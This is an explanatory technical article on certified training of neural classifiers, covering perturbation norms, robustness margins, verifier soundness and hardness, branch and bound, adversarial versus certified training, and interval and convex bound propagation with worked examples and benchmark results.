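# Certified training of neural classifiers for images, text and security

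## What does it mean to certify a classifier?

Certified training is a family of methods for building neural classifiers whose predictions can come with a proof. The proof shows that an attacker cannot change the predicted class of a particular input by altering that input within stated limits. For a photograph, the limit might be two brightness levels in each colour value. The subject grew out of the finding, in the early 2010s, that accurate image classifiers fail on inputs that people can hardly tell from ordinary ones. It draws on machine learning and on formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct.

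### The classifier and its weak spot

A neural classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and uses a series of layers to compute a score for each of a fixed number of classes. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a weight matrix $A$, a bias vector $b$ and an activation function $g$. The layer turns its input $x$ into $g(Ax+b)$, which becomes the input of the next layer. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0,t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear activation between them, the layers would combine into a single linear map. A ReLU network computes a function made of linear pieces, and the creases where these pieces meet make verification hard.

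The classifier picks the class with the highest score. Training first turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, so that scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The loss here is 0.42 if the first class is correct and 2.32 if the third is.

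An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, trace the discovery to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues. They reproduce the field's standard illustration, in which faint noise changes the prediction for a photograph from panda to gibbon. They also show a recording that people hear as "What is the time?" but a speech recogniser transcribes as "Cancel my meeting". Using such an input against a deployed model is called an evasion attack.

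### How large is a small change?

An analyst must put a number on "slightly" before proving anything about it. The perturbation set $S(x)$ contains every altered version of an input $x$ that the analyst assumes the attacker can produce, and specifying it defines the threat model. For images, this set usually contains every input within a radius ε of the original, measured in a norm, which assigns a length to a change.

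The two most common norms are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value, and ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Suppose an attacker raises a pixel's red value by 3 levels out of 255, lowers its green value by 4 and leaves the blue unchanged. The change has ℓ∞ size 4 and ℓ2 size $\sqrt{9+16}=5$, or 4/255 and 5/255 when the values are scaled from 0 to 1.

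The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms restrict changes to a whole image differently. A picture from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by two levels is a change of ℓ∞ size 2/255 and ℓ2 size $2\sqrt{3072}$, about 111 levels. An attacker restricted only to that ℓ2 size could instead change a single value by 111 levels, which the ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 forbids.

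Norm balls of this kind are a convention. Mangal and colleagues explain that the original motive was to keep the change invisible to people. *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale* (Li, 2023) defines a threat model more generally, as a family of sets that grows with a radius, which also covers rotations of an image up to a given angle.

### Robustness as a positive margin

Write $f_j(x')$ for the score of class $j$ on an altered input $x'$, and $y$ for the correct class. The classifier is locally robust at $x$ if every $x'$ in $S(x)$ receives the label $y$. The margin puts the same condition into a single number:

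$$m(x') = f_y(x') - \max_{j\neq y} f_j(x'), \qquad \text{robust at } x \text{ when } \min_{x'\in S(x)} m(x') > 0.$$

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines certification as checking whether the smallest margin over $S(x)$ is positive. With scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and the first class correct, the margin on the original input is 1.0, so the prediction is certified if the margin falls by less than 1.0 everywhere in $S(x)$. The cross-entropy loss depends on the same score differences. It equals $\log\bigl(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{-(f_y-f_j)}\bigr)$, so lower bounds on the differences give an upper bound on the loss. This makes it possible to train for provable robustness as well as check for it afterwards.

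Definitions differ on whether the predicted label must be correct. Mangal and colleagues require only that every altered input receive the same label as the original, so a stable but wrong prediction also qualifies. On a test set, where the correct labels are known, evaluators also require the prediction to be correct. Once the classifier is in use, nobody knows the correct label, so only stability can be proved.

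### Attacks, verifiers and three accuracies

An attack searches $S(x)$ for an input with a low margin. The standard method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss. Each input it tries gives an upper bound on the minimum margin, and an input with a negative margin disproves robustness. Failing to find such an input doesn't prove robustness. A verifier computes a lower bound on the minimum margin, which proves robustness if it is positive.

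*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a verifier as an algorithm that returns true, false or unknown. It is sound if every input for which it returns true is robust, and complete if it returns true for every robust input. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A verifier that never certifies anything is sound, and an attack that reports "robust" whenever it finds no adversarial example is complete. Verifiers used in practice aim to be sound. An incomplete one may return unknown on a robust input because its bounds are too loose, whereas a complete one, given enough time, ends with a proof or a counterexample.

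Soundness is normally defined for the network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. For example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-valued network but unsound for the network as it runs on a computer. Verifiers also have bugs. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list eight of thirteen tools with at least one result that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The number of such results ranges from one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for Agate, an early prototype.

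These methods yield three different accuracies for the same classifier. Take 100 test images.

- The classifier labels 82 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 82%.
- An attack then fools it on 11 of the 82. The other 71 survive, for an empirical robust accuracy of 71%. A stronger attack might break more, so this is an upper limit on true robust accuracy.
- A sound verifier proves 64 images robust, for a certified accuracy of 64%. A better verifier might prove more, so this is a lower limit.

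True robust accuracy therefore lies between 64% and 71%. Seven images are undecided because nobody has found an adversarial example for them or proved that none exists. The attack may have been too weak or the verifier's limits too loose, and the three percentages don't show which. Only 29 images are known failures, 18 that the classifier got wrong before any attack and 11 that the attack broke, so "64% certified" does not mean "36% breakable".

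### Why the undecided cases can stay undecided

A complete verifier with unlimited time would settle the seven. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the classic result on how much time it might need for ReLU networks. It showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input meets given linear constraints and produces an output in a given range, as an adversarial example does.

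Half of that claim is easy. Anyone who is handed a candidate input can check it by running the network, which places the problem in the class NP. For the other half, Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so as to satisfy a list of clauses, each of which demands that at least one of three statements hold. Code true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with statements $q_1,q_2,q_3$, the expression

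$$1-\max\bigl(0,\;1-(q_1+q_2+q_3)\bigr)$$

equals 1 if any of them holds and 0 if none does, and one ReLU computes it. A negated variable is just $1-q$. Add up the outputs for all $n$ clauses, and the total reaches $n$ exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. Network inputs are continuous, so something has to rule out values such as 0.5. One way is to compute $x-\max(0,2x-1)$, the distance from $x$ to the nearer of 0 and 1, and demand that it be zero. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would then be a fast solver for 3-SAT, and through it for every other problem in NP.

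Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violating input exists. A certificate asserts that none does, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) shows that several robustness questions of this "for every input" form are coNP-complete, where coNP contains the NP problems with their yes and no answers swapped. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves hardness even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves it for deep networks only four neurons wide that take a single number between 0 and 1 as input. The problem is solvable in polynomial time at width one and remains open at widths two and three.

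These are all worst-case results. Unless P equals NP, they rule out a polynomial-time method that works for every network, but proofs may still be easy to find for particular networks. Certified training aims to produce such networks.

### Branch and bound

Each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it. Fixing that choice for every ReLU turns the network into one linear map, which is easy to check, but as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes, $N$ ReLUs allow up to $2^N$ patterns. Branch and bound, the usual approach in complete verifiers, aims to check as few of them as possible. It first computes a quick lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If the bound is positive, the property is proved. If not, the algorithm picks a ReLU, splits the problem into the case where it passes its input and the case where it blocks it, and bounds each case again with the extra information.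 It drops cases with a positive bound and splits the rest further. As *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) sets out, the procedure ends when no case remains, which proves the property, or when it finds a concrete input with a negative margin, which refutes it.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy network small enough to work by hand. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range from −2 to 2, its two hidden neurons are $a=\max(0,x_1+x_2)$ and $b=\max(0,-x_1-x_2)$, and its output is $y=-a-b$. The task is to prove that $y>-5$. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between −4 and 4, so $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 4. Taken separately, these ranges give only $y\ge-8$, so the proof fails. This bound is loose because $a$ and $b$ can never both be 4. Splitting on $a$ gives two cases. Where $x_1+x_2\ge0$,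 $b$ is zero and $y=-(x_1+x_2)\ge-4$. Where $x_1+x_2\le0$, $a$ is zero and again $y\ge-4$. Both cases satisfy $y>-5$, so one split is enough to complete the proof.

Real networks need many more splits. Tools that combine branch and bound with fast bounding on graphics processors took the top places at VNN-COMP 2026, but they still leave some images undecided. Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One classifier, for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, has a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and the tool ran out of time on 6.58% of the test images. If the images that were neither certified nor timed out all count as refuted, true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version of the same network has 85.37% clean accuracy, 60.28% certified accuracy and 14.33% timeouts,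 so its range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The wider network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but because the ranges overlap, it may well be the more robust of the two. Across all six classifiers, 2,994 of 60,000 checks hit the limit, using almost 35 days of running time without an answer.

### What kind of guarantee

The certificates described so far are deterministic, meaning that if the verifier is sound, the claim always holds. Li's definition also admits probabilistic certificates, which come from procedures that sample at random and may issue a false certificate with probability at most α, a small value fixed beforehand. This probability is over the random samples, not over the perturbations, so a valid probabilistic certificate still covers every input in the perturbation set, including the attacker's best choice.

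Guarantees also differ in how many inputs they cover. Local robustness concerns the surroundings of one input, so each input needs its own certificate. A global property covers a whole region of possible inputs. Katz and colleagues proved global properties of prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. One such property is that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is sufficiently far away. Those networks take five numbers as input, so an engineer can define "far away" in terms of them. Nobody can write down which pixel arrays show a dog, as Bollig points out. Local robustness avoids this problem by using the label of a known example. Robustness also cannot hold around every possible image, because a classifier that uses more than one class has a boundary between them, and tiny perturbations change the class of inputs close to that boundary.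 Certified accuracy on a test set is therefore a count of local proofs, and it is an estimate for inputs outside the test set. A guarantee for a new input requires running the certifier on that input. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that do this during deployment and decline to answer when the check fails.

The families of certified training differ in where the proof comes from. Bound-based training propagates bounds through the network layer by layer, using interval arithmetic or tighter convex relaxations, and minimizes the worst loss those bounds allow. More recent methods combine such bounds with adversarial examples and accept looser guarantees during training, then use a strong verifier, usually branch and bound, to supply the proof afterwards. Lipschitz networks are designed to limit how far the scores can move for a given change in the input, so a large enough margin certifies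 the prediction. Randomized smoothing makes almost no assumptions about the network's internals. It classifies many noisy copies of the input and derives a certificate from the statistics of the vote, so its certificates are probabilistic.

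## How does certified training differ from adversarial training?

Both methods start from the same objective, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as two nested problems:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\,\max_{x'\in S(x)} L\bigl(f_\theta(x'),y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $L$ for the cross-entropy loss and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over labelled examples. The attacker looks for the altered input with the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses weights that keep that loss low (the outer minimum). Computing the inner maximum exactly for every training example would take far too long, so both methods approximate it. Adversarial training uses a lower bound on the true maximum, while certified training, in its basic form, uses an upper bound.

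### A limit from below and a limit from above

Adversarial training attacks each training example and then updates the weights on the altered input. Mądry and colleagues attack with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ perturbation set, PGD starts at a random point in the set and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\Bigl(x^{t}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

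The attacker raises or lowers each pixel value by the same step $\eta$, depending on the sign of the gradient. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any value that has left the set back into it. For example, with a radius of 8 brightness levels and a step of 2, a value 7 levels above the original that is raised again goes to 9 levels above and is brought back to 8. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε from the original input.

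PGD and other attacks search only within $S(x)$, so the loss they find cannot exceed the maximum over $S(x)$. To test how close PGD comes to that maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

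A sound verifier limits the loss from the other side. Write $\underline{m}_j$ for its lower limit on the score difference $f_y-f_j$ over $S(x)$, where $j$ is a wrong class, and $x_{\text{adv}}$ for the input that the attack found. Then

$$L\bigl(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv}}),y\bigr)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S(x)}L\bigl(f_\theta(x'),y\bigr)\;\le\;\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Bigr).$$

If a two-class classifier's smallest margin over the set is 0.6, its true worst-case loss is $\log(1+e^{-0.6})\approx0.44$. An attack that lowers the margin only to 1.0 gives a loss of 0.31, and a verifier whose lower bound on the margin is −0.5 gives 0.97. The prediction is robust because the true smallest margin is positive, but the verifier cannot prove this because its lower bound is negative.

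Adversarial training can fail because the loss may fall at the points the attack finds while staying high elsewhere in the set of allowed inputs. Certified training avoids this problem by minimizing an upper bound that the true worst-case loss can never exceed. However, part of that bound comes from combinations of neuron values that no input produces, and guarding against them reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

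### How defences broke

In the 2010s many researchers took the failure of an attack as evidence of robustness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that had no certificates. Seven of them made the gradient useless to an attacker, for instance by passing the image through a step with no derivative or by adding randomness, but inputs that fooled the network still existed. To find them, Athalye and colleagues ran the non-differentiable step as usual but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Against random defences they averaged the gradient over many draws. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They did not break adversarial training with PGD, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255.

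Two years later, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen more published defences. These had already been tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, but not thoroughly enough.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated results to PGD's fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same, but it pushes the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computed gradient rounds to zero and PGD stops moving. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that divides the gap between the top two scores by the gap between the first and third. For scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the ratio is 1.0/1.9, or 0.53, and multiplying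 the scores by 1,000 doesn't change it. Their version of PGD also halves the step size when progress stalls.

Their test suite, AutoAttack, combines two such versions of PGD with an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary and another that searches at random without gradients. It needs no tuning, so a defence's inventor cannot weaken the test by accident. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

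AutoAttack gave researchers a common way to measure robustness. The RobustBench leaderboard had used it to score more than 120 defence models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark. But it is still an attack, and Croce and Hein offered it only as a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

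### Teachers and students

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of training. De Palma trained a seven-layer convolutional network with ten-step PGD, then used it as a "teacher" for a "student" network with the same architecture. The student's loss combined attacks, interval bounds and a term that pulled its internal features towards the teacher's. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

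| Radius | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The certified column covers only the first 500 test images because running branch and bound on the teachers takes so much computation. The verifier had at most 600 seconds per image, and it certified six of the 500 images for the teacher at 2/255 and none for the teacher at 8/255. On the full test set, the students' certified accuracies are 64.60% at 2/255 and 35.52% at 8/255, so the 500-image sample did not overstate them by much.

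The teacher is better on both measures that need no proof, leading at 8/255 by 23 points in clean accuracy and almost five under AutoAttack. But no attack within the 8/255 set can push the student's accuracy below 35.52%, which is only 1.3 points under its AutoAttack result. The teacher has no such guarantee, and a better attack might reduce its AutoAttack accuracy of 41.62% by any amount.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a different distillation loss and the verifier α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher has 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% AutoAttack accuracy. The student has 79.21% and 68.39%, with 65.08% certified accuracy. At 8/255, clean accuracy is 73.55% for the teacher and 53.69% for the student, and AutoAttack accuracy is 41.99% and 36.69%. The student's certified accuracy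 is 35.84%.

Melis and colleagues estimate the certified accuracy of all their teachers at about zero, because the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are weak evidence for that estimate, since a verifier that could prove 20% of a network's images robust would still fail on ten in a row about one time in nine. Adversarially trained networks sometimes have certified accuracy close to 20%. For example, De Palma's teacher for TinyImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, has 17.4% certified accuracy at 1/255.

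The teacher isn't always more accurate under attack either. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at the large radius of 0.3, the student of Melis and colleagues has 94.64% AutoAttack accuracy and its teacher has 93.83%. The student's certified accuracy, a lower limit on its robust accuracy, is 93.98%. This is above the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy, which is an upper limit, so the student is certainly more robust than the teacher on this test set, though perhaps by only 0.15 points.

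### Why proofs fail on the teacher

Branch and bound has to split only on ReLUs that can be either on or off within the perturbation set. Suppose a verifier has bounded a ReLU's input between $l$ and $u$. The ReLU is stable and needs no split if $l\ge0$ or $u\le0$, and it is unstable if $l<0<u$. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) points out that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all unstable. In the worst case, the first needs $2^{100}$ cases and the second $2^{200}$.

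The adversarial loss does not directly reward ReLU stability because it depends only on the scores at the altered input. Those scores can be right even if many ReLUs switch on and off across the rest of the perturbation set.

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of this on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. With a limit of one hour per image, an exact verifier proved only 19 of the first 100 images robust for an adversarially trained network. It took an average of 2,970 seconds of the 3,600 allowed, about what one would expect if it had run out of time on nearly all of the 81 unproved images. They then trained a network with a penalty on large weights and removed the smallest weights afterwards. For this network, the verifier proved 89.13% of the test images robust with a limit of two minutes each, while clean accuracy fell from 99.17% to 98.99%. Adding a penalty on unstable ReLUs made verification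 another 4 to 13 times faster.

De Palma's teacher may likewise be robust on far more test images than the 1.2% certified at 2/255. Roughly 72% of the images are undecided, and the teacher may be robust on many or even all of them. Someone who needs protection from known attacks but not a guarantee has good reason to prefer the teacher.

### Using bounds to resist attacks

Certified-training losses can also help train networks that nobody intends to certify. PGD is slow because each step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. FGSM is faster because it takes only one step, but training with it is prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays accurate under the single-step attack while its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full ε, so the training examples lie only at corners of the perturbation set, and the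 network can learn to handle those corners alone.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, reproduced the collapse on CIFAR-10. It happened about halfway through training at a radius of 8/255 and by the third pass through the data at 24/255. They prevented it at both radii by training the network to keep its bounds narrow. One of their losses, Exp-IBP, multiplies powers of the adversarial loss and the interval-bound loss, $L_{\text{adv}}^{1-\alpha}L_{\text{IBP}}^{\alpha}$. Another method, ForwAbs, is a penalty that takes less computation. It passes the width of the input interval once through the network with every weight replaced by its absolute value, and adds the resulting output width to the loss.

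They also compared training methods on a seven-layer network with a long training schedule. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over five runs. N-FGSM adds strong random noise to FGSM, so the collapse occurs only at larger radii.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
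| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| Interval bounds only | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, the network trained only on interval bounds is more accurate under attack than the one trained with ten-step PGD, even though its training included no attacks. Its accuracy under attack is 16.73%, and almost all of that is certified. Both networks are weak, though, since giving every image the same label would score 10%. The lead at 16/255 is within the variation between runs, and at 8/255 the PGD-trained network is more than ten points ahead. Training with PGD also gives higher accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

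The benefit also depends on the network. At the start of training, the interval-bound loss is more than ten billion times as large in an 18-layer network as in the shallower ones. When that network was trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, averaging the adversarial and interval-bound losses caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255, where N-FGSM alone had avoided it.

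## How is a network trained on bounds over all perturbations?

Training on bounds requires a lower bound on the margin for every training example at every step. The bound must be quick to compute and have a gradient, so that the trainer can change the weights to raise it. Interval bound propagation (IBP) meets both needs with about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) made it a competitive training method. Its bounds are among the loosest in use, yet the best methods still relied on them in 2026, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

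### Intervals, layer by layer

IBP gives every number in the network an interval that contains all the values it can take over the perturbation set. An ℓ∞ perturbation set is already a collection of intervals, called a box, because each input value $x_i$ can be changed to anything between $x_i-\varepsilon$ and $x_i+\varepsilon$ independently of the others.

An affine layer computes $Wx+b$. Suppose its input lies in a box with centre $\mu$ and half-widths $r$. At the centre, the output is $W\mu+b$. Moving input $j$ by up to $r_j$ shifts output $i$ by up to $|W_{ij}|\,r_j$, and in the worst case all these shifts have the same sign. The output box therefore has centre and half-widths

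$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so it turns the interval $[l,u]$ into $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$. IBP alternates these two rules until it reaches the scores.

Only the first step depends on the perturbation set. For an ℓ2 radius ε, the half-width of each first-layer neuron's interval is ε times the ℓ2 norm of its weights. For text, a box around the word vectors of all permitted substitutes can replace the ℓ∞ ball.

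A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how the intervals become too wide. The input is (0.6, 0.4) and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.1. The hidden units are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.5)$, and the margin is their sum minus 0.4.

| Quantity | Centre | Half-width | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| $x_1-x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 |
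| $x_1+x_2-0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Margin | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.7 |

Neither hidden interval extends below zero, so the ReLUs leave both unchanged. IBP's lower bound on the margin is −0.1, so it cannot certify the prediction. But the margin is $(x_1-x_2)+(x_1+x_2-0.5)-0.4=2x_1-0.9$, whose true minimum is 0.1, so the prediction is robust. IBP's bound is too low because it bounds the two hidden units separately. The first unit reaches its minimum of 0 only if $x_2$ is 0.5, and the second reaches its minimum of 0.3 only if $x_2$ is 0.3, so no single input gives both minimums.

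### The loss on the worst-case margin

Training minimizes an upper bound on the loss, computed from IBP's lower limits on the score differences. If the example has two classes, its clean loss is 0.55, its true worst-case loss is 0.64 and its IBP loss is 0.74. Gradient descent can reduce the IBP loss by raising the centre of the margin's interval or by narrowing the interval. Narrowing it makes the network easier to certify.

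Gowal and colleagues bound the differences between class scores directly, without bounding each score first. Suppose a hidden unit $a$ lies between 1 and 2, the correct class scores $3a$ and the wrong class scores $2a$. Bounded separately, the correct score is at least 3 and the wrong one at most 4, which only guarantees a margin of at least −1. But the margin is $3a - 2a = a$, which is at least 1. Merging the subtraction into the last layer's weights gives this tighter bound, and in their tests it produced small but consistent gains.

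### Linear relaxations

Tighter methods bound each neuron with linear functions of the previous layer, then substitute backwards until the bounds depend only on the input. In the example, $x_2$ cancels, which leaves $2x_1-0.9$ and gives the exact minimum of 0.1.

Approximation becomes necessary at an unstable ReLU, whose input $t$ ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replace the bent graph of the ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains it:

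$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge t,\qquad z\le\frac{u\,(t-l)}{u-l}.$$

Finding the smallest margin is then a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly, but solving one for every training example and every wrong class would take too long. Wong and Kolter instead use the dual, a companion maximization problem in which every permitted solution, optimal or not, gives a valid lower bound on the margin.

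They show that the dual has the form of a network run backwards, much like the backward pass of ordinary training. It starts from the score difference and multiplies by the transposed weights of each layer. At a ReLU, it multiplies by 1 if the ReLU is always on, by 0 if it is always off and, in the fixed solution they choose, by $u/(u-l)$ if it is unstable. At the input, this produces a vector of coefficients $a$, and the lower limit is

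$$a\cdot x+\text{(bias terms)}-\varepsilon\lVert a\rVert_1-\text{(a correction for unstable ReLUs)}.$$

The ℓ1 norm $\lVert a\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a linear function's coefficients, so $\varepsilon\lVert a\rVert_1$ is the most an attacker can lower the function's value. In the example, $a=(2,0)$ and the lower bound is $1.2-0.9-0.1\times2=0.1$.

Doubling the radius to 0.2 makes the first hidden unit unstable, because $x_1-x_2$ now ranges from −0.2 to 0.6. The multiplier is 0.75 and the limit is −0.15, compared with a true minimum of −0.1 and an IBP limit of −0.3. In CROWN, a related bounding method, the lower line for each unstable ReLU depends on which side of zero its interval mostly covers. Here the line gives $z\ge t$, and the resulting limit equals the true minimum of −0.1.

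The triangles need values of $l$ and $u$ for every hidden neuron. Wong and Kolter compute these layer by layer with the same backward procedure, and this step accounts for most of the computation. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) for ordinary training, 3.5 for IBP and 8.5 for adversarial training. Wong and Kolter's method took two minutes, even with a later speed-up based on random projections.

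Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, cut this cost with CROWN-IBP. It uses cheap intervals for the hidden layers and makes a single backward pass of CROWN for the final margin. The trainer then mixes two lower limits,

$$(1-\beta)\,\underline m_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\,\underline m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}},$$

and usually lowers β from 1 to 0 during training. An average of two valid lower limits is itself valid, so the loss remains an upper bound at every stage. CROWN-IBP thus supplies tighter bounds early on, when intervals are at their loosest, and leaves the final stage to IBP.

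### Semidefinite relaxations

In a network with one hidden layer, the input affects the margin's gradient only by determining which ReLUs are on. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used this in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) to bound how far the margin can fall. Within an ℓ∞ radius ε, the margin falls by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient anywhere in the perturbation set. They let each ReLU's slope take any value from 0 to 1 and looked for the combination with the largest norm. In the worked example, the largest norm is 2, so the bound is $0.3-0.1\times2=0.1$, which is again the exact minimum.

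For larger networks, finding this maximum resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph in two. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore replaced the products of pairs of unknowns with the entries of a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1, but need not correspond to any actual choice of slopes. The result is a semidefinite program, which is convex. In the example, this replacement raises the maximum from 2 to $1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.41, and lowers the certified margin to 0.059. The program depends on the weights but not on the input, so one solution for each pair of classes covers the whole data set. For training, they used the dual, which mainly requires computing the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

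Wong and Kolter's method had the advantage of covering deep and convolutional networks. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang later extended the semidefinite approach to ReLU networks of any depth in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018). They used it to verify three networks trained without this relaxation and obtained meaningful guarantees for them.

Semidefinite programs are still slow for large networks. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a compromise for verification that keeps products only for selected pairs of neurons and replaces the single large matrix condition with many small 2 × 2 conditions. Given the same bounds on the neurons, its results are at least as tight as those of the linear program and no tighter than those of the semidefinite one. The method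 also runs faster verifiers first and uses tighter ones only for wrong classes not yet ruled out. On a fully connected MNIST network, this staged approach matched the semidefinite verifier's certified accuracy and cut the average time by up to 86.3%.

### The training schedule

Zhang and colleagues report that training on the IBP loss alone frequently diverges. In a network with random weights, the intervals widen from layer to layer, and at the output they are so wide that the loss hardly reflects the data. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with a radius of zero and raise it slowly to the target, a phase known as ramp-up. They also mix in the clean loss,

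$$L=\kappa\,L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\kappa)\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

and lower κ from 1 to 1/2 along the way. At zero radius the two losses are equal, so training starts as ordinary training. The final training radius can exceed the one used for certification, which sometimes gives better results on new images.

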